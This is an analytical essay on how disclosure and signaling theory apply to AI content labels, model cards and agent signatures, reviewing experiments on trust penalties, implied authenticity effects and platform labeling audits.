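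Unraveling also stops when some receivers don't treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose half of all buyers assume a silent seller is average, a 3 on the five-level scale, and the other half correctly infer which levels stay silent. If only levels 1 and 2 are silent, the second group expects 1.5, so a silent seller is rated 2.25 on average. A level 2 seller then gains by staying silent, even though disclosure is free and everyone knows that sellers have the information. Jin and colleagues ran the five-level game in a laboratory and found that receivers guessed too high when senders withheld their number.

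### When anyone can make the claim

Unraveling also requires claims that buyers can check. Where they cannot, a signal may still work if it costs the worse type of sender more than the better type. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, applicants know their own ability better than employers do. A degree can identify able applicants even if the course taught them nothing, provided that less able applicants find it more costly to complete. Let B be the benefit of being taken for the better type. The signal separates the two types if it costs the better type less than B and the worse type more than B. If it costs both the same, either both send it or neither does, and the receiver learns nothing from the signal or its absence.

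A self-declared label such as "made without AI" fails this test, because ticking a box takes an honest creator and a liar the same few seconds. LeeYouk uses signaling theory's term "conventional signal" for such a label, which is only as reliable as the social enforcement behind it. A "handicap signal", by contrast, has a cost that can make deception unprofitable. Enforcement can create a similar deterrent for a self-declared label by penalizing liars. If a false claim is worth 10 to the liar and the penalty for being caught is 100, lying is profitable until the chance of being caught reaches 10%.

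Cryptographic signatures meet Spence's condition for distinguishing Google's agents from impostors, who lack Google's key, but not for distinguishing good agents from bad, since a malicious operator can create its own key as easily as an honest one can.

A creator who declares that an image was made with AI can no longer pass it off as a photograph, whereas an honest creator who does so risks only that viewers will think less of the work. The declaration is therefore good evidence that the creator isn't trying to deceive viewers about how the image was made. In Spence's model, employers reward people who send the signal, but viewers tend to penalize creators who label their work as AI-made.

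### The trust penalty for disclosing AI use

In the unraveling argument, the best senders disclose first, which makes the remaining silence look worse. An AI label reverses this incentive. The senders whom viewers trust most are people who took a photograph, and they have nothing to declare, so only senders whom the label will hurt can use it. On a feed where 30% of images are AI-made and nobody labels anything, a viewer gives each image a 70% chance of being real. A creator who labels an AI image lowers the viewer's estimate to zero and gets nothing in return. Unraveling could start only with photographers who prove that their pictures came from a camera, and most cameras cannot provide that proof yet.

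The best-known measurements of the penalty for disclosing AI use come from 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published in 2025. Trust fell in every one, according to a university news article, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Trust also fell with gentler wording, such as a note that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the output. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) describes the experiments as preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plans in advance. It gives the number of participants as more than 3,000, while Ober gives more than 5,000.

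Schilke and Reimann attribute the fall in trust to a loss of perceived legitimacy, because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking. LeeYouk notes that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann add that the fall was slightly smaller among people with a positive view of technology and largest when someone else exposed the AI use.

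The threat of exposure gives people a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose that disclosing AI use lowers trust in someone by 18% and being exposed lowers it by 30%, a figure invented for the example. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. Few creators are that likely to be exposed, since people are poor at recognising AI text and images. Dibia cites a study of 14,419 self-published novels in which books with a lot of detected AI text sold on a commercial scale, and none of them disclosed any use of AI.

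A similar penalty applies to fiction. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, readers rated the same writing 6.2% lower on average when they learned that AI had been involved. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the effect. In a 2023 draft of early results, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, they had reported that disclosure made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories.

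Other results also run against a universal penalty:

- Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 readers with machine-learning expertise to rate abstracts of research papers on a scale from −2 to 2. Some were told how each abstract had been written, and the others had to guess. Trust was higher among those who were told, at 0.78 against 0.38 for human-written abstracts and 0.83 against 0.28 for human-written abstracts that AI had edited. For abstracts written entirely by AI, it hardly differed, at 0.54 against 0.51.
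- Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no AI notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only the detailed notice reduced trust and willingness to subscribe.
- *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 2,610 people who used an AI system. A basic notice that it was AI changed their view of it no more than having no notice did.
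- In advertising, the effect has gone both ways, according to a review of the research in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026).

Most of these results make sense if the penalty depends on what people would otherwise have assumed. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, readers who had to guess thought AI had probably played a part in every kind of abstract, including those written by people. For them, "human-written" was good news, and "edited by AI" may have been better than they feared. People who use an AI system presumably already know that it is one. Dibia cites earlier research in which the penalty emerged only in mixed settings, where people believe that some content is AI-made and some is not. Partial adoption produces that setting, where an honest label moves an item from the uncertain group to the distrusted one.

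The two small studies cannot rule out a modest penalty, and asking half of the readers to guess may have made them suspicious. The experiments by Schilke and Reimann and by Raj and colleagues are much larger and cover many situations, so they are better evidence that a penalty exists where readers would have assumed human work. For senders who have to disclose something, the finding by Prajod and colleagues suggests that the vaguest notice brings the smallest penalty, although two thirds of their participants said they preferred the detailed one.

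Creators seem to expect a penalty for disclosing AI use. LeeYouk interviewed the producer of an Instagram magazine who had used AI to extend pictures to fit the page. The producer didn't disclose these edits, partly because they seemed minor and partly for fear that viewers would think the whole post was AI and scroll past. In a survey of 777 researchers cited in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), possible reasons for not disclosing AI use included judging the use appropriate and feeling that it had become normal. People who reason this way don't think they are hiding anything, but their work looks the same as that of someone who is.

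### Which assumption fails for each signal

For AI labels, the first problem is verification. A person who took a photograph without AI usually has no way to prove it, so the senders who would begin the unraveling cannot take part. Honest users of AI also lose viewers' trust when they disclose it. When a label is missing, viewers cannot tell whether the poster declared nothing or the platform lost the mark. So a large group of photographers, creators who would rather avoid the label, and deceivers stays silent, with no pressure on any of them to disclose.

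For **agent signatures**, the main failure is that site owners do not know whether the sender could have signed. Signatures are easy to verify, and signing takes little effort once an agent's operator has set it up. But many operators have not, and even Google signs only some of its agents' requests. Signing may also hurt the sender, because a site that turns machines away can block an honestly signed agent while letting through an unsigned one that imitates a browser.

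For **model cards**, there is less doubt about whether the sender has anything to disclose. A developer of a leading model is unlikely to have run no tests, and xAI said it had tested Grok 4, which it released without a card. The remaining explanations are the drawbacks of publishing and insufficient scepticism among customers. A card takes work, may help competitors or lawyers, and creates an expectation that the next model will have one too. If customers buy the model anyway, the developer loses little by staying silent. Outsiders can also only partly verify a card, because they often cannot rerun the tests behind it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Life Gives You AI* that developers can select what goes into voluntary model cards, and that withholding stays profitable without rules that are enforceable and hard to game.

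For **published test results**, the main doubt is whether the developer ran the test. A company that suspects a bad result can choose not to run the test, and then it has nothing to withhold. A company that ran the test and disliked the result can also say it never ran one, because that claim is as hard to check as the salesman's claim to have reported everything.

Developers can also choose which tests to report. Milgrom analysed a salesman whose buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst of those reported. By that logic, the reader of a card with five benchmark scores should expect any unreported scores to be no better than the weakest of the five, if the scores are comparable and the developer has the unreported ones.

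Selected results can still help people choose. Erlei and colleagues simulated a market in which participants could hand tasks to AI systems, some of them poor. When participants saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they avoided poor systems at high rates and did better than participants who saw neither. The gains shrank when poor systems made up most of the market.

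## Do people read anything into a missing label?

Voluntary disclosure depends on people treating silence as a warning, but the concern with AI labels is that people will treat silence as reassurance. Economists and psychologists have tested both reactions in experiments. On average, participants inferred something from a missing signal, but often less than the evidence justified. In one large study, they also treated a missing label as evidence on a question that the label did not address.

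### Silence as bad news

Jin and colleagues turned the five-level example from the unraveling argument into a game, which 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the players anonymously and showed one of them, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or skip reporting. The receiver saw the number or a blank space and then guessed the number in steps of a half. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed higher. The instructions explained that a blank meant the sender had chosen not to report.

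Senders reported most of the high numbers, but they hid a 2 at least half the time, although unraveling predicts that only a 1 stays hidden:

| Secret number | Reported, players got no feedback | Reported, players got feedback | Predicted by unraveling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | Any share |
| 2 | 42% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| 4 | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 100% |

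Without feedback, receivers who saw a blank guessed 2.26 on average, while the hidden numbers averaged 1.77. A receiver who ignored the sender's choice would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers, so receivers made about 60% of the correction from 3 to 1.77. A sender with a 2 could therefore expect to do slightly better by hiding it, since the average guess after a blank was above 2. Receivers also guessed too high in a version with ten numbers, where they guessed 3.4 after a blank and the hidden numbers averaged 2.6.

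After the last round, senders estimated how receivers had responded to a blank, and their average estimates were within 0.15 of the truth. Receivers were less accurate about senders. They thought that just over a quarter of senders had reported a 2, when 42% had, so they overestimated how often a blank concealed a 2. In some sessions players switched roles at random, so the same person could be shrewd as a sender and naive as a receiver. Jin and colleagues also estimated how naive each receiver was, and most were near one of the extremes, reading a blank either almost correctly or as if it carried no information.

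When receivers played a final round for ten times the money, they still lost about the same share of their possible earnings. Their guesses did improve in sessions where players learned the secret number after every round. Over the first 15 rounds, receivers in those sessions guessed 2.19 on average after a blank, when the true average was 1.90. Over the last 15, they guessed 1.50 when it was 1.46. Without feedback, guesses in the last 15 rounds were still too high by 0.59 among players with fixed roles and by 0.42 among those who switched roles. After round 45, the researchers showed some players how often senders in their session had reported each number, but those players' guesses did not improve over the next five rounds.

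Jin and colleagues conclude that unraveling is most likely for qualities that buyers discover quickly and repeatedly, such as whether a cereal is crunchy, and less likely for qualities such as the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. Most AI signals are more like the second kind, because a customer who chooses a model with no published safety tests seldom finds out what the tests would have shown. They also cite a field study of films that studios withheld from critics until release, which found that these films tended to be worse and that audiences did not fully infer this.

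Receivers in the laboratory game knew that the sender had a number and had hidden it, so there was no innocent explanation for silence. That makes the game a clean test of scepticism but a poor guide to how sceptical people should be elsewhere. Someone who finds no camera credential on a photograph doesn't know whether one ever existed or whether anyone hid it, so assuming the worst would be a mistake.

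### Silence as good news

Pennycook and colleagues, whose model predicted extra belief in headlines without warnings, call this the "implied truth effect". They measured it in two experiments.

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. The other saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election, on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered ratings of tagged headlines by 0.032 and raised ratings of untagged headlines by 0.011, about equally for true and false ones.

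The second experiment used a bolder warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and asked 1,568 people whether they would share each headline. The researchers told participants that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines and that an unstamped headline was either unchecked or true. People who saw no stamps were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. People who saw stamps were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped false headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. They were also willing to share more of the true headlines, 44.5% compared with 40.9%.

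Much of this extra trust was reasonable. Each person in the group with warnings saw 20 unstamped headlines, 16 true and 4 false, so an unstamped headline had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% for all the headlines. The extra trust was misplaced for the 4 false headlines, which the checkers had missed.

A third group saw a "TRUE" stamp on three quarters of the true headlines and a "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false ones. This left four true and four false headlines unstamped, so the lack of a stamp was no longer evidence either way. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, with people willing to share 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines. Only 16% of this group said that unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 38% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps.

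However, the "TRUE" stamp made people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp. They were willing to share 35% of them, compared with about 41% when no headline had a stamp. This puts honest publishers at a disadvantage when nobody has checked their stories. The experiment was also unusually favourable to the remedy because the researchers stamped equal shares of true and false headlines, the only case in which a missing stamp is neutral.

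### AI labels and the implied authenticity effect

The equivalent for AI labels is the implied authenticity effect, in which labels on some AI-made items raise trust in the items without labels. The experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues described earlier did not test for it. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint, tested for it in two survey experiments with 11,044 people. Respondents judged political news posts, and those who saw labels on only some of the AI-generated images rated the unlabeled content as more authentic. The labels also made people less likely to believe or share a post when its claim was true, so a publisher who illustrates an accurate story with a labeled AI image loses some credibility.

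Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured the effect among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 mock Instagram posts, mostly about politics, in random order. Six contained real news photographs, and six contained images made or altered with AI that had circulated online, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. After each post, participants rated whether the event shown had happened. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random for each person, carried a label that read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

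The "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived authenticity of the images that carried it by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.28. Participants seem to have taken both labels as a general call for caution. Unlabeled images were rated 0.057 standard deviations more authentic in the groups that saw labels than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). On the 0-to-1 rating scale, these effects were a drop of about 0.09 points for labeled images and a rise of 0.019 for unlabeled ones.

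Whether this is good or bad depends on which images gained. Real photographs gained 0.024 points, which was statistically significant, and unlabeled AI images gained 0.011, which was not. The difference between the two gains was also not significant, so it is unclear whether labels helped people trust the right images. Pawelczyk and colleagues say that the study was too small to settle the matter. Participants could already distinguish the two types fairly well. Unlabeled real photographs scored about 0.63 and unlabeled AI images about 0.27, averaged over six images of each type. People would have less to go on besides the label if the fakes were more convincing.

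The sample also leaves out many of the people platforms might worry about most. The average participant was 31, and only 20 of the 877 were 55 or older. Participants rated their own internet skills at 4.3 out of 5.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" or "Verified" label, following Pennycook and colleagues. The headline experiment suggests that such a label would put photographers whose cameras cannot add credentials at a disadvantage, as it did the publishers of unchecked true stories.

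### How much extra trust was justified?

Bayes' theorem gives a standard for judging the German result. Six of the 12 images were AI-made, and three of those carried a label. That left nine unlabeled images, of which six were real. A viewer who knew these figures would raise the chance that an unlabeled image was real from 50% to 67%, an increase of 17 percentage points.

Participants were also judging the pictures themselves, so a fairer comparison starts from their ratings. If the ratings are read as probabilities, which is only roughly right, coverage of 50% should double the odds that an unlabeled image is real. That would raise an average photograph from 0.63 to about 0.77 and an average AI image from 0.27 to about 0.43. Both increases are around 0.15, but the actual increase was 0.019. Participants gave the missing label roughly an eighth of the weight a fully informed viewer would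 have given it.

This does not show that participants reasoned badly, because they did not know that half of the images were AI-made or that half of those had a label. They were told only that they would see images and judge whether the events had happened. A perfect Bayesian who assumed that about 7% of AI images carry labels would also show a rise of 0.019 from an even chance, and 7% is not an absurd guess for Instagram in 2025. The same average could also arise if most participants ignored the missing labels while a few drew strong conclusions from them, as the receivers did in the game by Jin and colleagues.

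The experiment shows that labeling some images changes how people see the rest, and in this setting the change was in the justified direction. It does not show whether people would trust unlabeled images more if they knew that 90% of AI images were labeled, or stop trusting them if they knew that only 5% were. To find out, researchers would have to tell different groups different figures, or ask participants how many AI images they thought had no label. Pennycook and colleagues told people how many headlines had been checked, and found larger effects than in their first experiment. But they also made the warning more conspicuous and asked about sharing instead of accuracy, so it is unclear whether the explanation caused the larger effects.

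### Labels can also make people suspicious

A missing label may reassure people less if labels elsewhere have made them more sceptical. *It Works When It Works*, a preprint, reports two online experiments with political images. In the first, an AI label made people think a human had contributed less to an image, whether or not AI had made it. The label did not affect whether they believed what the image showed or said they would engage with it. The second tested how people responded to unlabeled AI images after seeing labeled ones. The total effect was close to zero, which the preprint attributes to two opposing reactions. Earlier labels made an unlabeled image seem more authentic, but they also made people more sceptical of images in general.

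Both reactions are reasonable, because viewers can use the labels they do see to estimate how common AI-made images are. Suppose someone thinks 10% of the images on a feed are AI-made, then raises that estimate to 18% after seeing several labels. If half of AI-made images are labelled, a missing label halves the odds that an image is AI-made, which brings the chance back down to about 10%. The viewer trusts an unlabelled image as much as before, even though both the labels and their absence affected the judgement. The total effect can therefore be zero even when people pay close attention to missing labels.

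This result conflicts with the German one less than it seems to. *It Works When It Works* measured trust in unlabeled AI images, and the German study also found no significant change for those images. The German study's clear gain was for real photographs. Participants also answered different questions. In one study they judged whether a human had made the picture, and in the other whether the event had happened.

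Whether labels mostly reassure viewers or make them suspicious probably depends on what they expected. A viewer who already expects a feed to be full of AI images learns little from seeing labels, so reassurance should dominate. A viewer who had assumed that every picture was real may become more suspicious overall. The same platform could see one effect soon after it introduces labels and the other a year later.

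### Trusting a claim because its picture has no label

An AI label describes how an image was made, but people often want to know whether the claim beside it is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment designed to separate these two questions. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union saw 24 social media posts and judged whether the claim in each was true. The posts paired AI or human-made images with true or false claims, with six posts for each combination.

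A control group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on all 12 AI images. For the last group, a third of the posts were mislabeled, with four AI images left unlabeled and four human-made images labeled "AI-Generated". The researchers told both groups with labels that the platform had a system for labeling images that might be AI-generated, but not how well the system worked.

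Labels made people better at rejecting false claims paired with AI images but worse at accepting true ones. They also made people more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images. The fitted statistical model implies that the share of those claims that people judged correctly fell by roughly three percentage points. Labels made no measurable difference to how people judged true claims paired with human-made images. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than those who saw none.

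In the group with perfect labels, a missing label always meant that the image was human-made, but it gave no information about whether the claim was true. Half of the claims in the 12 unlabeled posts were false, the same share as among the labeled posts. A Bayesian who knew the design would have ignored the labels when judging claims.

Participants did not know how the experiment was designed, and their reaction could make some sense outside it. Suppose that 40% of false posts and 10% of true posts use AI images, and that every AI image has a label. A missing label then cuts the odds that a post is false by a third, because 60% of false posts and 90% of true ones have no label. This shortcut is more useful the more often false posts use AI images compared with true ones. It fails when a genuine photograph has a false caption, because even a perfect labeling scheme would not put an AI label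 on that post.

Participants kept relying on labels even when some posts were mislabeled. Among posts with AI images, the third group still tended to treat a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. For human-made images, their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group with perfect labels, but few of these posts were mislabeled, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

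This contrasts with what people said in the researchers' earlier focus groups. Many of the 18 participants expected to lose confidence in labels if they came across mistakes. Half considered an unlabeled AI image the more worrying error, and a few expected users to rely too much on whether an image had a label. Some said they would lose trust sooner if the unlabeled picture was obviously made by AI. A convincing fake wouldn't give them that cue. People can notice a labeling mistake only when they can already tell whether the image is real, and in those cases they hardly need the label.

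### Is the extra trust harmful?

The implied authenticity effect looks like a minor problem because it is small. Based on the German figures, the lower belief in labeled AI images outweighs the higher belief in unlabeled ones once about 17% of AI images are labeled, assuming the unlabeled ones gain the overall 0.019 points. If they gain only the 0.011 estimated for AI images alone, the threshold is about 10%. It may be lower still, because the study measured these gains at 50% coverage and they would probably shrink if labels were rare. On these numbers, a platform that labels a third of its AI images would reduce average belief in them, with the added benefit of making viewers slightly more confident in real photographs.

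Pawelczyk and colleagues warn against dismissing the effect on these grounds. Platforms are unlikely to label everything, they argue, so even a small rise in trust could add up across a large amount of unlabeled misinformation. The warning applies most to deceptive images, because their makers avoid labels. On the feed in the earlier example, only 2 of the 30 deceptive posts carried labels. If the German figures applied to those posts, belief in each of the two labeled posts would fall by 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 1, and belief in each of the other 28 would rise by 0.011 to 0.019 points. Average belief in the deceptive posts would rise by 0.004 to 0.012 points, which is too little for any individual viewer to notice.

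The direction of the change is more worrying. On that feed, a missing label makes a post slightly more likely to be deceptive, so viewers should become a little warier of unlabeled posts, but they would become a little more trusting instead. Viewers made the same kind of error with false claims that had human-made pictures in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, trusting them more than the missing label justified. In the German study, a missing label justified more trust than viewers gave it.

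A larger effect would therefore not always be worse. If a platform labeled 99% of AI images, including the deceptive ones, its viewers ought to trust unlabeled images much more than the German participants did. The harm comes when viewers' trust doesn't match the share of AI images that a platform labels. Viewers have little chance of correcting this because they cannot see how many AI images a platform has failed to label, and they rarely learn afterwards whether an unlabeled picture was real. In the game by Jin and colleagues, receivers who learned the answer after every round eventually interpreted silence almost perfectly, while those without this feedback were still guessing too high after 45 rounds.

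## What does an unlabeled post tell a viewer?

Testers can estimate how often a platform fails to label AI images by making some, posting them and counting the labels. Indicator did this on five large platforms in October 2025 and again in March 2026. In the second test, LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67% of the AI posts, but Instagram labeled only 14%. At Instagram's rate, a missing label tells a viewer almost nothing. Many labels go missing because a mark has to get through several stages between the tool that makes an image and the viewer's feed.

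### From the generator to the feed

The tool that makes an image first has to mark it. When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street, OpenAI puts a Content Credential in the file and, since May 2026, a SynthID watermark in the picture itself. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it uses both because a credential holds more detail but is easy to lose, while a watermark holds little but can survive a screenshot. Google also uses both, and Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal. Many other tools add nothing, and as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out, their makers have little incentive to start. According to OpenAI's help page, its coverage leaves out models that it is about to retire, and the marks on images made with its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud vary by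 model.

The mark then has to survive until someone uploads the file. Taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can remove a credential. Watermarks are tougher, but heavy cropping or compression can make them undetectable. The broadcasters' association EBU (2026) found that Google's detector missed an AI image after someone photographed it on a screen. The EBU also cites a July test in which Meta's detector failed to recognise some images from Meta's own generator after Reuters cropped them. Some people also offer tools that they say remove SynthID watermarks.

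There are sometimes good reasons to remove credentials. IPTC (2026) advises news publishers to strip all existing credentials from a picture before publishing it and add a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. This protects sources, because a credential can record where and when someone took a photograph.

Uploading an image can also remove its credential. LinkedIn reads credentials and shows a "cr" icon on images that have them, but the copy it displays no longer contains the credential. If a user saves that copy and posts it on Pinterest, Pinterest can recognise it as AI-generated only by a watermark or some other clue.

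Next, the platform has to recognise the mark. IPTC inferred from the March audit that Instagram ignored C2PA credentials. An image from ChatGPT could therefore reach Instagram with its credential intact and still get no automatic label. Watermarks can also go unrecognised, because each system needs its own detector and the companies keep their methods secret to make removal harder. C2PA's standard requires checking software to query every registered watermarking system in turn.

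A platform can also look for statistical traces of AI generation instead of marks. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, released in summer 2026 for newsrooms and moderators, works this way. It can catch videos from tools that add no marks, but it only gives a probability, and the EBU got mixed results from the demonstration version.

Finally, the platform has to show viewers what it found. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity at Adobe and helped develop C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Platforms can also label one copy of a file and miss another. In June 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for not automatically labeling every copy of the same manipulated media, which it called "incoherent and unjustifiable", according to Euronews (2025). Two people could thus see the same clip on the same platform, one with a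 label and one without, and draw different conclusions about it.

The share of AI images that end up labeled is the product of the success rates at each stage. If 80% of AI images get a mark, 80% of those marks survive, the platform recognises 80% of the surviving marks and it displays a label for 80% of those, then only 41% of AI images end up labeled. On a feed where 30% of images are AI-made, an unlabeled image would still have a 20% chance of being AI-made.

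The words in a post are harder to watermark than the picture. In October 2026 OpenAI began watermarking text that ChatGPT writes for users in the EU by slightly adjusting the model's choice of words. Because watermarks are hard to detect in short passages, the EU's code of practice does not require one on outputs under about 150 words, so most captions would be exempt. Detection often fails in longer texts too. In OpenAI's tests across the EU's 24 official languages, detection rates ranged from 42% for Romanian to 69% for Spanish at a false-positive rate of 1%, though OpenAI can strengthen the watermark where it is weak. Only approved organisations, such as research institutions, can use the detector, so ordinary readers cannot check a post for the watermark.

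### What the audits found

For its first audit, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest labeled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labeled only the AI videos made with its own tool.

For the second audit, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67% of the AI posts, YouTube about half, and TikTok a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google had become more consistent about adding C2PA metadata to its output.

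LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored about 67% because each could read the marks of two of the three companies, so the figure would not hold for every batch of AI images. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised output from OpenAI and Meta but not Google. If Indicator had used only OpenAI's tools, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube would all have scored 100%. With only Meta's tools, LinkedIn would have scored zero.

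So a missing label on LinkedIn in March was good evidence that a picture had not come straight from ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, but no evidence about whether it had come from Meta AI. Instagram, which Meta owns, did not do much better with Meta AI's images. If a third of the 105 images on Instagram came from Meta AI, as the scores for LinkedIn and Pinterest suggest, Instagram failed to label at least 20 of about 35.

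### What an unlabeled post is worth on each platform

The table shows the coverage formula applied to the March figures, assuming that 30% of posts are AI-made and that no genuine post carries an AI label. The last column also uses the assumption that half of all AI posts come from tools whose output is never labeled.

| Platform | AI posts that got a label | Chance that an unlabeled post is AI-made | The same chance if half of AI posts never get a label |
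|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | 12% | 22% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 18% | 24% |
| TikTok | About 33% | 22% | 26% |
| Instagram | 14% | 27% | 28% |

The last column is probably closer to what viewers faced in March. Indicator used tools from three companies that all mark at least some of their output, and two of those companies use both credentials and watermarks. Indicator also posted files it had just made, whereas many images in a feed have already passed through screenshots, messaging apps and other platforms. It did not try to avoid a label, as someone trying to deceive viewers would. The share of each platform's AI images that comes from tools that add no marks is unknown, so the 50% is only an illustration.

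Coverage may have risen since then. Indicator had published no newer audit by mid-October 2026, but several platforms have changed their practices. The marketing writer Satish M (2026) reports in *AI Labels Everywhere* that YouTube began to label some undisclosed photorealistic AI content automatically. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X was still testing automatic detection in November. Labeling laws also took effect in the EU and California in August.

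On December 2, Instagram announced a stricter policy on AI labels (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Creators already had to label realistic AI-generated images and videos, and Instagram will now stop recommending unlabeled posts when its systems detect such content. If this works, a missing label will mean more on a recommended post than on one from an account the viewer follows, because recommendations will contain fewer unlabeled AI posts. The policy does nothing about AI posts that the systems miss. Instagram also admits that its systems may make mistakes, so some genuine photographs may lose reach, though creators can ask for a review.

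A suspicious viewer can download the image and run it through a detector, but a negative result is also weak evidence that the image is not AI-generated. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies that offer generative AI tools. They found none for seven of them. Of the six detectors they found, only one recognised every image its own company's tool had made.

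Each of these detectors generally looks for one company's output, so a viewer who doesn't know where an image came from has to try them all. Suppose that 60% of AI images come from companies with public detectors and that each detector catches 90% of its own company's images. Trying every detector would catch 54% of AI images. On a feed where 30% of images are AI-made, an image that no detector flagged would still have a 16% chance of being AI-made.

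### Unlabeled songs

Music services started labeling later than image platforms. *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 YouTube began to show an "AI" label on songs that its systems identify as made mainly with generative AI. One example is a song whose composition and vocals were both produced by a model. A song in which AI played a smaller part may therefore have no label even if the detection works perfectly.

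In December, the *Guardian* reported on a leaked study by one of the three major record companies, which it did not name. The study found AI-generated tracks with millions of plays that had no label. *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026) lists Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube as services that had left well-known AI artists unlabeled. According to *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026), a release could have a label on one service and none on another. Since the song is the same, the missing label reflects the service's rules and detection.

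The services gave different explanations for the missing labels. Spotify said that it doesn't label "AI personas" unless listeners might mistake them for humans, but the *Guardian* found unlabeled AI artists presented as human musicians. Apple Music asked the record labels and distributors behind the tracks to review them and add AI tags, so its tagging depends partly on the companies that supply the music. Deezer, which the study rated the most consistent, said that uploaders can get past its detector with tools that remove traces of AI. It expected a future update to catch the unlabeled tracks.

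The published accounts give examples but not the share of AI tracks that are labeled. Record companies also have an interest in showing that services label AI music badly, because they compete with it for listeners. Still, the examples are easy to check, and YouTube updated the tracks that the *Guardian* pointed out.

AI music is common enough that even good labeling would leave considerable doubt about unlabeled songs. Deezer reported in 2025 that 44% of the songs uploaded to it were AI-generated, and Tidal recently put its own share above 43%. At 44%, a service would have to label 93% of AI uploads to reduce the chance that an unlabeled upload is AI-made to 5%. The 93% figure applies to someone picking new uploads at random. Most listeners hear a much narrower selection, in which the share of AI music may be far smaller. Tidal plans to ban AI-generated music from mid-December, after which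 listeners would have to judge how well it enforces the ban instead of looking for a label.

### Undisclosed AI in advertisements

The lowest disclosure rate comes from advertising. In September 2026, Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting synthetic media, collected 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram ads. Its detector flagged 3,379 of them as AI-generated or manipulated, and the ad text mentioned AI for only two of those. Of the AI files that Resemble labeled for style, it classed 70% as photoreal, meaning they could pass for a real photograph or video (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*).

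If these figures are right, an ad has an 8.9% chance of containing AI media, whether or not a viewer notices that its text doesn't mention AI. Disclosure is so rare that its absence is practically useless as evidence.

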